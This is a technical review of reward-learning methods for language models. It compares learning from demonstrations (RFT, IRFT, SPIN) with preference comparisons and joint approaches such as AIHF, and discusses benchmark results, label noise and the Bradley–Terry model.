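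With the policy held fixed, training with the gradient above also has no natural stopping point, because a reward model that separates the two sources perfectly can still widen the gap by scaling up its scores. In practice, the short training limits this. RFT takes roughly as much compute as standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which also trains a reward model and then a policy.

### Learning an implicit reward

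Implicit reward-learning fine-tuning (IRFT) does without the separate reward model. Li and colleagues replace r with the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), much as Rafailov and colleagues did for DPO. The model writes a response ỹ to each prompt in the demonstration set, and training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\tilde y\mid x)}\right)$$

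This is the DPO loss with the demonstration as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one, except that the paper's formula omits β, which the experiments set to 0.1. After K updates the model generates new answers, and the cycle repeats T times. IRFT needs no more memory than SFT, and the only extra time it takes is for generating answers.

The role of the model's own answers is subtler than the formula suggests. Without the logistic function, and with a fresh sample for every update, the second half of the gradient would average out to zero:

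$$\mathbb{E}_{\tilde y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big] = \sum_{\tilde y}\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

The reference model is fixed and adds nothing to the gradient, so only the SFT gradient would remain. Apart from sampling noise, IRFT differs from SFT for two reasons. Its samples come from a slightly older version of the model, so training lowers the probability of text the model used to write. The logistic function also gives more weight to examples where the demonstration's reward is not yet far above the sample's.

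Li and colleagues prove that both algorithms approach a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Their bound on the squared size of the gradient shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{TK}} + \frac{1}{T}$$

The second term comes from the samples becoming outdated, and more updates per cycle do not reduce it. For T = 1, the setting Li and colleagues used for RFT, the bound doesn't shrink however long training lasts. The proof also covers the plain gradient, without the logistic function that IRFT uses in practice.

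### Self-play fine-tuning as a special case

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, had already derived nearly the same loss by treating training as a game between two players. In their method, SPIN, the first player learns to distinguish demonstrations from the model's answers, and the second learns to write answers that the first cannot distinguish from demonstrations. The first player is the model now in training, and the second is the model from the previous iteration. SPIN scores each response by the log ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, which reduces the two players' updates to a single loss. This is the IRFT loss with the previous model as the reference.

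One example in the SPIN paper is a question about how commuters in Southampton usually travel. In the demonstration, the assistant says that it has no current data and that buses have historically been most popular. The fine-tuned model instead gave exact, probably invented, percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. SPIN treats that reply as the rejected response. After one iteration, the model described the city's transport in general terms and gave no percentages. SFT on the demonstration alone would have had no loss term penalizing those percentages.

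Li and colleagues show that IRFT with T = 1 is the first iteration of SPIN, where the starting model, the reference and the source of the samples are all the same model. Later iterations of SPIN use the latest model as the reference, whereas IRFT as written keeps the original one. This difference changes how much weight each example gets. IRFT can also refresh the samples several times during a single pass through the data.

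The theory of SPIN shows where this kind of training leads. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the exact minimum of the loss at iteration t is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where π_D is the distribution of the demonstrations. Suppose there are only two responses, each making up half of the demonstrations, and the model gives the first a probability of 10%. With β = 2 the next model gives it 25%, and with β = 1 it reaches 50% in one step. With β = 0.5 it overshoots to 90%, and the following iteration brings it back to 10%. Chen, Deng and colleagues recommend a larger β as the model approaches the demonstrations, for the sake of stability. Real training runs stop well before the exact minimum, so they need not swing as widely as this.

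They also prove that SPIN stops changing the model only when the model's distribution matches that of the demonstrations, and they acknowledge that this limits its performance. Two later papers question whether SPIN converges to that distribution in practice. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) traces SPIN's instability over successive iterations to its objective, under which any policy can become optimal. In the limiting case, where the model's answer is identical to the demonstration, the two log ratios cancel and the loss is log 2 for every policy.

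The same paper finds a mismatch between SPIN's training reward and how the model generates text. *SPACE* (2025) instead trains the model to classify individual responses as real or synthetic. With this training, the model's distribution provably reaches that of the demonstrations and stays there. In its experiments, this method outperforms SPIN.

### Separation on Anthropic-HH

The best-known evidence comes from the Anthropic-HH preference pairs. Li and colleagues discarded the rejected responses and kept as demonstrations the 10,000 chosen responses that scored highest under an existing preference-trained reward model. They trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, with SFT, RFT and IRFT, using Pythia-1B as the reward model for RFT. They measured the log-probability gap on test pairs.

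After SFT the gap was negative on average, so the model favoured the rejected responses. After RFT and IRFT it was positive, although none of the three models was trained on rejected responses. One would expect this kind of result if contrast with the model's own answers teaches it something about preferences.

The gaps are numerically small, but the size of the effect is unclear. In their conference slides, Li and colleagues plot the gaps on an axis marked from −0.04 to 0.12. If these are gaps in the log probability of whole responses, as the paper defines them, a gap of 0.12 makes the chosen response only 13% more likely than the rejected one. If they are averages per token, the effect would be much larger, because the differences add up over the response.

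The raw gap describes the trained policies, so it is only indirect evidence about the learned reward. RFT produces a reward model that could have scored the same test pairs directly, but Li and colleagues don't report those scores.

Comparing SFT with IRFT is more informative than looking at either gap alone. If both policies started from the same model, subtracting one gap from the other cancels that model's gap and leaves the difference between their implicit-reward gaps, divided by β. IRFT's implicit reward therefore separated these pairs better than SFT's did, on average, but the comparison does not show whether it ranked most of them correctly.

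### Accuracy of the implicit reward

The appendix of the same paper contains a direct test of rankings, with a different model and different data. Li and colleagues started from Zephyr-7B-SFT, a chat model with seven billion parameters, and trained it further on demonstrations from UltraChat, a set of dialogues that OpenAI models generated. They used LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Then they calculated implicit rewards on pairs from UltraFeedback, which they had not used in training, and counted how often the preferred response scored higher:

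| Method | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|
| SFT | 42.6% |
| SPIN (one round of samples) | 42.8% |
| IRFT (five rounds of samples) | 55.6% |

IRFT ranks pairs better than chance and scores 13 percentage points higher than SFT, which supports the view, but it beats chance only slightly. The paper doesn't give the number of pairs; if there were 400, the confidence interval would run from about 51% to 61%. According to Chen, Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 judged the UltraFeedback pairs they used for comparison, so agreement with labels of this kind is not quite the same as agreement with people.

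The scores for SFT and SPIN are odd. SFT's 42.6% is clearly worse than guessing, unless the test was very small, and reversing its ranking would give 57.4%, more than IRFT achieves. So the implicit reward after SFT did contain information about the preferences, but with the wrong sign. Length may be the reason, because the implicit reward adds up over tokens. If further training makes most tokens in other models' text slightly less likely, long responses, which are often the preferred ones, lose the most. Li and colleagues don't test this explanation. If it is right, part of IRFT's advantage could also come from a change in how it treats length.

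SPIN's result is a problem for the explanation that Li and colleagues favour. SPIN also contrasts demonstrations with the model's own answers, yet it ranks the pairs no better than SFT, so contrast alone was evidently not enough here. The only intended difference between SPIN and IRFT in this test is how often the model wrote new answers, once or five times over the same amount of training. Fresh samples may matter that much, because old ones stop reflecting the model's current faults. But a single comparison with one model is weak evidence for this, and there is no accuracy figure for RFT's explicit reward model.

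### Effects on the policy

Chen, Deng and colleagues reported large gains from SPIN. They started with an earlier version of Zephyr-7B-SFT and 50,000 UltraChat prompts, and raised the model's average score on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard from 58.14 to 63.16 over four iterations. The benchmarks test commonsense reasoning, general knowledge, truthfulness and school mathematics. After one iteration, the model matched a version trained with DPO on about 62,000 preference pairs judged by GPT-4, and after two it did better. Further SFT on the same data raised the score by less than one point.

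Li and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated SPIN, which they attribute partly to a newer starting model that was already better at mathematics. Their average scores on the same six benchmarks, with all the weights trained, were:

| Method | Passes through the data | Pythia-1.4B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 37.27 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 2 | 37.27 | – |
| SPIN, 1 round | 2 | 37.35 | 60.32 |
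| IRFT, 5 rounds | 2 | 37.36 | 60.71 |
| IRFT, 8 rounds | 2 | 37.43 | 59.85 |
| SPIN, 2 rounds | 4 | 37.18 | 61.02 |
| IRFT, 10 rounds | 4 | 37.69 | 61.03 |
| IRFT, 16 rounds | 4 | 37.57 | 60.25 |

Both methods improved the larger model by up to about 1.5 points. IRFT with five rounds of samples beat SPIN by 0.4 points after two passes, but after four passes SPIN matched the best version of IRFT. More rounds made the larger model worse, and Li and colleagues suggest that frequent sampling adds variance and that users may have to tune how often they sample. On the small model the differences are a few tenths of a point and could easily be noise.

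The order was clearer in the LoRA runs, where SFT scored 59.86, SPIN scored 60.13 and IRFT scored 60.87. All these benchmarks have fixed answers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean people would prefer the model's responses.

The test of RFT comes closer to measuring preferences. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on all 160,000 chosen responses in Anthropic-HH, then continued with either SFT or RFT on the selected 10,000. A gold reward model scored the RFT model's responses higher on average than those of either SFT model, and more often scored them higher in direct comparisons. But the same gold model had selected the 10,000 demonstrations, so the RFT reward may reflect some of that model's quirks as well as what people like.

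Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory guarantees a stationary point but does not show which policy that is, and that using a second model or generated answers requires considerable extra computation. They leave to future work larger models, harder tasks, and the question of how the model's own answers help it tell preferred responses from rejected ones.

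## The case for preference comparisons

Li and colleagues get their comparisons without a labeller by assuming that a demonstration is better than whatever the model writes. But the model's answer may be as good as the demonstration or better, and their training will still lower its reward. With preference data, a labeller who reads both can mark the model's answer as better.

### What a labeller adds

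SFT does not teach a model which mistakes matter. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), a paper on training OpenAI's models to summarise Reddit posts, criticises the SFT loss for not distinguishing between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym.

Comparison labels can show how much each difference between outputs matters, which demonstrations do not. If labellers reliably reject summaries with invented facts but split evenly between summaries that differ only by a synonym, the fitted reward will be much lower for an invented fact and about the same for either synonym. A label holds at most one bit of information, far less than a demonstration of several hundred tokens. But that bit is about quality as the labeller sees it, while most of the information in a demonstration is about its exact wording.

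Both responses can also come from the model being trained, so the reward model can't identify the preferred one by its source. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons over several rounds. They report that 41% were between two summaries from the same model, 44% were between a model's summary and the one the Reddit poster wrote, and the rest were between summaries from different models. More than 8,000 were between two summaries from the same policy after reinforcement learning, so the final reward model was trained on labels for the kind of text that optimisation produces.

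People can also recognise good answers that they could not have written. Stiennon and colleagues expect reward modelling to scale better than imitation to tasks where good demonstrations take a lot of skill or time. Labellers preferred the summaries from their policies trained on comparisons to those written by the original Reddit posters, although the posters' summaries, at 24 to 48 tokens, were not a very strong baseline.

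Judging also has limits. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), contractors talked to pairs of Anthropic's models and picked the more helpful and honest one. They preferred a 13-billion-parameter model to a 3-billion-parameter one 66% of the time, but preferred a 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion one only 55% of the time. The researchers don't believe the two largest models were equally capable, and attribute the small margin to the contractors' brief instructions and their incentive to finish quickly.

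### Imitation and comparison on nine tasks

In the same paper, Askell and colleagues ran an early direct test of the two kinds of training, using seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and nine datasets of good and bad responses. For imitation, they trained a model on the good response in each pair and ranked test responses by log probability per token. For preference modelling, they trained a model on both responses with the Bradley–Terry loss to give each response a single score.

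They divided the datasets into two groups. In the "ranked" group, quality is a matter of degree:

- Learn to Summarize, which is the data of Stiennon and colleagues, divided into 64,000 training pairs and 29,000 test pairs
- HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of an event
- Utilitarianism, where the task is to pick the more pleasant of two scenarios

In the "binary" group, a response is either right or wrong. This group contains Python functions that pass or fail their tests, Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage), and four sets of moral judgements.

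On all three ranked datasets, preference modelling was far more accurate than imitation, and it often improved more with model size. On the six binary datasets, the two methods performed similarly.

Askell and colleagues find it fairly intuitive that preference models do better than imitation where quality is a matter of degree. Imitation has to either use only the best examples, which leaves little data, or copy many mediocre ones. Suppose a summary deserves 5 out of 10. It beats a summary that deserves 3 and loses to one that deserves 7, and a preference model can learn from those two labels that it ranks between them. Imitation raises the summary's probability if it was the chosen response in the training pair, regardless of how good the other response was.

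The tie on the binary moral judgements may also arise because each response is one of two labels, such as "good" or "bad". Raising the probability of one label lowers that of the other, so imitation already contrasts the two. This can't be the reason in the coding task, where a function has endless possible implementations.

For the coding task, the team collected about 500,000 Python functions from public repositories and had models rewrite them. The training pairs contained only this model-written code, so that a preference model could not succeed by telling human code from machine code. The team then sampled 100 new attempts at each test function and checked whether the top-ranked attempt worked. Imitation did about as well as preference modelling, probably because the models had already trained on a great deal of Python. The team contrasts this with experiments on mathematics, which used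 only thousands of training problems. In those experiments, a model trained to tell right solutions from wrong ones gained more from extra data than imitation did.

In some runs, giving the preference models more attempts to choose from made the chosen attempt less likely to work. Askell and colleagues count this as a failure of robustness.

These results count against using an SFT model's log probability as a reward on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. They don't test a reward learned by contrasting demonstrations with the model's own answers, as in the method of Li and colleagues. The paper's closest experiment to that pretrained reward models on pairs of texts before fine-tuning them on a small labelled dataset. In one version, each pair was two Reddit comments, and the one with more votes counted as better. In the other, text from a language model that imitated the good comments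 replaced the worse comment, so the reward model had to tell demonstrations from policy samples.

Pretraining on the human-against-model pairs gave better results on HellaSwag, somewhat better results on Learn to Summarize, and mixed results on moral judgements. Askell and colleagues suspect that the advantage arose because models wrote every wrong answer in HellaSwag and many of the summaries. A reward model could pick the right answer on HellaSwag just by recognising machine-written text, so the gains may be weak evidence for learning from demonstrations.

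### Log probability as a predictor of labellers' choices

The size of the gap on summaries is clearer from the original study. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often various simple measures agreed with a labeller's choice between two summaries. Both summaries in a pair came from the same model with the same sampling settings. The measures included the log probability under their SFT model and ROUGE, a standard score for overlap with a reference summary. With 6.7-billion-parameter versions of the SFT model and the reward model, the agreement rates were:

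| Model that wrote the summaries | SFT log probability | Reward model | Longer summary | ROUGE | Another labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B after SFT, Reddit | 61.9% | 70.8% | 54.4% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| 6.7B after SFT, Reddit | 54.3% | 69.7% | 56.9% | 56.9% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B after reinforcement learning, Reddit | 47.3% | 62.3% | 55.8% | 49.9% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B after SFT, news articles | 47.6% | 66.5% | 62.4% | 55.2% | 66.9% |

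The reward model agrees with labellers 9 to 19 percentage points more often than log probability does, with standard errors of about 1 to 2 points on each figure. It agrees with a labeller roughly as often as a second labeller does. These results include news articles, which it never trained on, so what it learned from Reddit carried over to some extent. Computing log probability with a larger SFT model does not reliably help. On the 6.7B model's Reddit summaries, log probability under a 1.3B model did just as well (54.5%).

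Length explains part of the gap. The shorter summary had the higher log probability in 64% to 74% of pairs, while labellers tended to prefer the longer one. But Askell and colleagues used log probability per token on the same data, which removes most of the bias towards shorter summaries, and preference modelling still did much better. The results on news articles are weaker evidence for preference modelling, because simply picking the longer summary comes within about 4 points of the reward model.

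Summaries from the reinforcement-learning policy were harder to rank, both for people and for the reward model. The policy had trained against the reward model, so presumably few of its summaries still had faults that the reward model could detect. People agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on these summaries, and ranking them by log probability was no better than guessing.

### Accuracy in 2025

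Preference-trained reward models have since become much larger undertakings. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained eight reward models on 26 million of them. These models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and use the plain Bradley–Terry loss. Two of them appear below with two strong earlier models, the team's own previous model and INF-ORM:

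| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Skywork model, 27B | 94.3 | 75.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 67.6 |
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 75.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 74.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (Qwen3) | 93.7 | 78.2 | 70.6 | 75.1 | 82.6 |

The smallest new model matches human votes slightly better than the 70-billion-parameter one and scores higher on correctness, which suggests that the data mattered more than model size. RewardBench no longer separates the top models. Liu and colleagues found that a rise in RewardBench scores from about 80% to above 90% did not consistently come with improvements on other benchmarks, and that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data.

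The strongest of the eight, built on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2, where chance is 25%. This was the highest score in Malik and colleagues' ranking, which covers models up to about mid-2025. The model scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but 77.6% on mathematics and 66.3% on following precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model that they prompted to act as a judge, scored lower overall, at 79.5%, but higher on mathematics, at 89.8%.

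The 55.6% that Li and colleagues measured for IRFT is low compared with these figures. It comes from different test pairs and a much smaller training run, so the difference can't be attributed to the kind of data alone.

It is also less clear than in 2020 whose preferences these are. People labelled only a small part of the Skywork data. Annotators with access to search engines and code execution checked some of the pairs, and language models then labelled similar pairs using the human judgements as examples. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. Language models and reward models checked the other 25 million or so, without further human labelling. The results strongly support training on comparisons, but they are weaker evidence that a person has to make each one.

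### The cost of comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues spent thousands of labeller hours on their dataset, and doubling its size raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 points. Using demonstrations would save much of this time if they already exist, as they do for any developer who has done SFT. If someone has to write them, the advantage is much less certain. The team wanted to compare their method with SFT on high-quality demonstrations that took the same labeller time, but writing them would have been prohibitively expensive. Their study therefore shows that comparisons worked well on top of existing demonstrations, but not that an hour spent comparing is worth more than an hour spent writing.

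Developers can collect fewer new comparisons by using ones that people have already made for other reasons. Askell and colleagues built 5.8 million training pairs from votes on Stack Exchange answers, 1.1 million from votes on Reddit comments, and 1.4 million from Wikipedia edits that reversed suspected vandalism. Pretraining on these pairs significantly improved reward models with more than about a billion parameters when they were then trained on only 500 task-specific pairs, and helped less when they were trained on 5,000.

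Even here, the result depended partly on imitation. Pretraining with the preference loss alone helped when there were few task-specific pairs, but with more pairs it did worse than skipping that pretraining. It worked well once the team added an imitation loss on the better text. They suspect that the preference loss on its own teaches trivial features such as length.

Developers can also spend labels where the reward model needs them. In each Skywork round, the team looked for new pairs similar to those in the human-checked set. Where p is the probability that the current reward model gave to the human choice, the number of new pairs was

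$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A pair that the model ranked wrongly brought in up to eight similar ones, and a pair that it ranked correctly with 90% confidence brought in one. Most of the labelling then fell to language models, which is far cheaper than hiring people. Those models probably owe some of their judgement to earlier preference training, though, so part of the cost was simply paid before.

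### Noisy labels

In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, two labellers who judged the same pair agreed 72% of the time. This sounds bad for a method that depends on labels, but random errors do less harm than one might expect. Suppose a share P of careful labellers would choose response A, and labellers record the opposite of what they mean in a random fraction ε of cases. The share of recorded choices for A is then

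$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)P$$

As long as ε is below one half, P′ is above 50% exactly when P is. With P = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, P′ is 0.74. The fitted reward difference between the responses shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05 but keeps its sign. With this kind of noise, the learner needs more pairs, and small differences are the first to become hard to detect.

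Stiennon and colleagues usually collected a single label per pair because they preferred to cover more pairs, even though taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Dropping the labels that labellers were less confident about made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the labellers who agreed least with the researchers did not help.

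Systematic errors are more dangerous because more data won't remove them. When labellers edited summaries to improve them, the 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher about 83% of the time, close to the 84% to 86% rate at which other people preferred it. But when the edits shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% to 66% of the time. The reward model had learned a stronger bias towards length than the people who trained it had. Demonstrations don't avoid this problem, since demonstrators have habits too.

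### Reliance on the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single number per response explains people's choices, so it can't represent some patterns of preference. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no reward can reproduce these preferences, because the differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) sum to zero and so can't all be positive. A reward learned only from demonstrations also gives each response one number and has the same limitation.

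The Bradley–Terry model fits reasonably well where researchers have checked it. Askell and colleagues found that all but their smallest preference models were very well calibrated on test summaries, so when a model predicted a 70% chance of one summary winning, labellers chose it about 70% of the time. They limit this finding to data like the training data. Liu and colleagues compared several reward models built on Gemma 2 27B, and the one trained with the plain Bradley–Terry loss had a higher average score than those with modified losses. They don't claim that this holds for other models.

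A more practical complaint is that a binary label records which option a labeller prefers but not how strongly. If a labeller strongly prefers A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C, but the two binary labels don't imply this. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) recovers some of the missing information from signals such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Because some labellers are faster than others, the method compares times only within groups such as one labeller's choices.

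Within such a group, it sorts the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest. Let $d_j$ be the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one in the j-th comparison. Training then maximises the probability of the observed order:

$$P = \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{e^{d_j}}{1 + \sum_{i=j}^{k} e^{d_i}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with no preference either way. This comparison always comes last, which pushes every $d_j$ above zero. With only one comparison in the group, the formula reduces to $e^{d}/(1+e^{d})$, the Bradley–Terry model.

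On artificial data with simulated response times, Kaufmann and colleagues needed only 61% to 83% of the comparisons to match a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the full set. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the response times, so it came from the timing. They also report gains in language modelling, where they treated agreement between annotators as a sign of a strong preference.

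## The case for using both kinds of data

The standard training sequence uses demonstrations to train the policy and preference pairs to train the reward model. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Joint Reward and Policy Learning with Demonstrations and Human Feedback Improves Alignment* that this wastes information. Demonstrations and preference pairs reflect people's preferences in different ways, they say, so a reward model fitted to pairs alone is probably less accurate than one fitted to both. Their method, Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), extends the demonstration-only method, which several of them developed.

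An earlier version of the paper, *Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024), gives a second reason for changing the sequence: a reward model fitted only once becomes less reliable as the policy's responses change.

### One reward behind both

There are several ways to combine different kinds of feedback, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. One can convert one kind into another, use each for a different purpose, or assume that the same reward lies behind all of them. AIHF makes this last assumption. It looks for a single reward that explains both what demonstrators write and what labellers choose:

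$$\max_{\theta}\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

As in the demonstration-only method, π_θ is the optimal policy for the reward r_θ under the KL penalty. The weights γ and α set how much each dataset counts. Training alternates between updating the reward model and the policy, as in RFT, but each reward model update also raises the rewards of the chosen responses above those of the rejected ones in the preference pairs.

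With γ = 0, the reward no longer depends on the policy, and the method reduces to ordinary reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues also derive a variant that needs less compute. They substitute the implicit reward for r in the preference term and train the policy directly, which gives the SFT loss plus the DPO loss, a combination already known as regularized preference optimization.

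The two terms share a reward but predict different choices. In the earlier example about sleep, the specific answer scores 1 point more than the vague one, but its probability under the reference model is 0.001, compared with 0.004 for the vague one. A labeller shown both would choose the specific answer 73% of the time. With β = 1, a demonstrator who wrote one of the two would write the specific answer only 40% of the time, because the reference probabilities also affect this prediction. This makes some sense, since good answers are easier to recognise than to write. But the reference is a language model, and an answer that is improbable under it may be natural for a human to write.

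Zeng and colleagues note that the two models of choice coincide when only two responses are possible and the reference gives them equal probability. With β = 1, a demonstration then counts the same as one comparison. Suppose 60 of 80 demonstrators write response A and 20 write response B, while labellers comparing the two choose A 8 times out of 20. The comparisons alone give A a reward 0.41 lower than B's. Pooling all 100 choices gives A 68% of them and a reward 0.75 higher than B's.

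If the labellers' 12–8 vote against A was due to chance, the demonstrations have corrected the ranking. But if labellers really do prefer B and demonstrators write A out of habit, the demonstrations have reversed a correct ranking. The joint method helps most when there are few preference pairs and labellers and demonstrators want the same thing.

The result also depends on the weights. Because the objective averages over each dataset, 80 demonstrations count no more than 20 pairs unless the developer sets γ higher than α. With equal weights, A's share in the example would be 57.5% instead of 68%. *MAVRL* (2026) avoids setting such weights by hand by using Bayesian inference, in which each kind of feedback changes the estimate according to how probable it would be under each candidate reward. In its experiments on reinforcement learning benchmarks, combining several kinds of feedback recovered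 rewards more accurately. The method still needs a realistic model of how people produce each kind. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that sources of reward information may conflict, and someone then has to decide how to combine them.

### Varying the number of pairs

Li, Zeng and colleagues tested the effect of the data mix by combining 10,000 demonstrations with either 5,000 or 10,000 preference pairs. The resulting policies had these average reward scores:

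| Preference pairs | Standard sequence | AIHF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.710 | 1.167 | 0.457 |
| 10,000 | 0.896 | 1.190 | 0.294 |

AIHF does better with 5,000 preference pairs than the standard sequence does with 10,000, and it improves very little when given the other 5,000. Its advantage is larger when there are fewer pairs, as the argument predicts.

Doubling the pairs added 0.186 to the standard sequence's score, which allows a rough estimate of how many pairs the demonstrations replaced. If every further doubling added as much, the standard sequence would need about 27,000 pairs to match AIHF with 5,000. This estimate rests on only two data points, and the number would be higher if returns from extra data diminish, as they usually do.

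However, the team took its Anthropic-HH demonstrations from the chosen responses in preference pairs, leaving out the rejected responses that labellers had compared them with. Restoring those rejected responses could give the standard sequence up to 15,000 pairs instead of 5,000. If it kept improving at the same rate, it would then score about 1.0, much closer to AIHF's 1.167 but still below it.

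These scores also measure the final policies, not the accuracy of the rewards. AIHF uses demonstrations to learn the reward and updates the reward as the policy changes. The standard sequence does neither, and either difference could account for the improvement.

The team also ran experiments on simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where the demonstrations were better than any of the behaviour in the pairs. This setup favours adding demonstrations, because more pairs of the same quality would have trained the reward model to rank mediocre behaviour more accurately without including any examples of the best behaviour.

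### Accuracy on RewardBench

A more direct test of the reward uses Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. The researchers trained reward models on UltraFeedback pairs alone or on those pairs plus UltraChat demonstrations, and tested them on RewardBench. They also calculated the implicit reward of a policy trained on the pairs with DPO. Zeng and colleagues give these accuracies (two of the Chat figures follow from the averages):

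| Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, implicit reward | 37.4% | 55.9% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, pairs only | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| AIHF, pairs and demonstrations | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

Adding demonstrations raised the average by 1.5 points, and the whole gain comes from reasoning. On the other three categories together, the joint reward is about half a point worse, which is well within sampling error. The 7.5-point gain on reasoning is too large to be sampling error on 1,431 pairs, but it comes from a single training run, and there are no separate results for mathematics and code.

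The result also has no obvious explanation. The demonstrations may have taught the reward model to recognise more careful reasoning, or they may have changed its preference for some feature of style that happens to help on the mathematics pairs. A bias towards the human-written solutions in those pairs is unlikely to be the reason, because this training only compared text written by models. The demonstrations came from OpenAI models, and the responses they were compared with came from a fine-tuned Mistral model.

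The test also covers less of the method than its name suggests. The base model wrote the responses that were compared with the demonstrations, and the reward model then trained on the combined data, without alternating between reward and policy updates. The pairs-only reward model had already benefited from demonstrations, because it started from a model trained with SFT on UltraChat. The experiment therefore measures the value of using the same kind of demonstrations a second time, as synthetic preference pairs.

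More labelled pairs might have achieved as much. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 points, close to the 1.5 points here, although the tasks are very different. The smallest Skywork model, trained on 26 million pairs, reached 85.2% on RewardBench with less than a tenth of Mistral's parameters. It had a newer base model and carefully filtered data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the number of pairs, but it shows how much accuracy could still improve without using demonstrations to train the reward.

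DPO trained on the same labelled pairs as the Bradley–Terry model, but its implicit reward is barely better than guessing on average and far worse than guessing on Chat. So when an implicit reward learned from demonstrations ranks responses poorly, the lack of comparisons may be only part of the reason.

### Earlier work on robots and games

Robotics researchers combined demonstrations with preference comparisons before anyone did so for language models. Demonstrating a task with a robot arm is awkward, so the demonstrations are often poor. Comparisons are easier to give, but the robot may need a large number of them to learn a complicated reward.

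Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to narrow the range of plausible rewards and then asked people to compare movements. The robot also used the demonstrations to choose which movements to ask about. In simulations, this was significantly more efficient than asking for comparisons without demonstrations. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) extended the approach with an algorithm that indicates when to use each kind of data and accounts for how well a person can answer a given question.

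Written as a formula, with d for the demonstrations and q for the answers to the comparison questions, the belief about the reward is

$$P(r \mid d, q) \propto P(r)\,P(d \mid r)\,P(q \mid r)$$

if the demonstrations and the answers are independent once the reward is known. This has the same structure as the joint objective, where the logarithm turns the product into a sum. But the robot chooses its questions after seeing the demonstrations, so it can spend them on whatever the demonstrations left unclear. AIHF works with pairs that someone has already collected, and some of them may repeat what the demonstrations already show.

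In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. Each agent first learned to imitate human play. An annotator then compared clips of its play, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from up to 6,800 of these comparisons. In most runs the annotator was a program that used the true score, which let the team repeat the experiment many times.

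The value of the demonstrations varied greatly between games:

- In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent has to explore a long way before it scores, comparisons alone led to no progress.
- In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.
- Hero also benefited greatly.
- In Enduro, a racing game, the demonstrations did harm. Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the relatively poor play of the human expert, which the trained agents surpassed in every condition.
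- In the remaining games they made no significant difference, except possibly in Seaquest.

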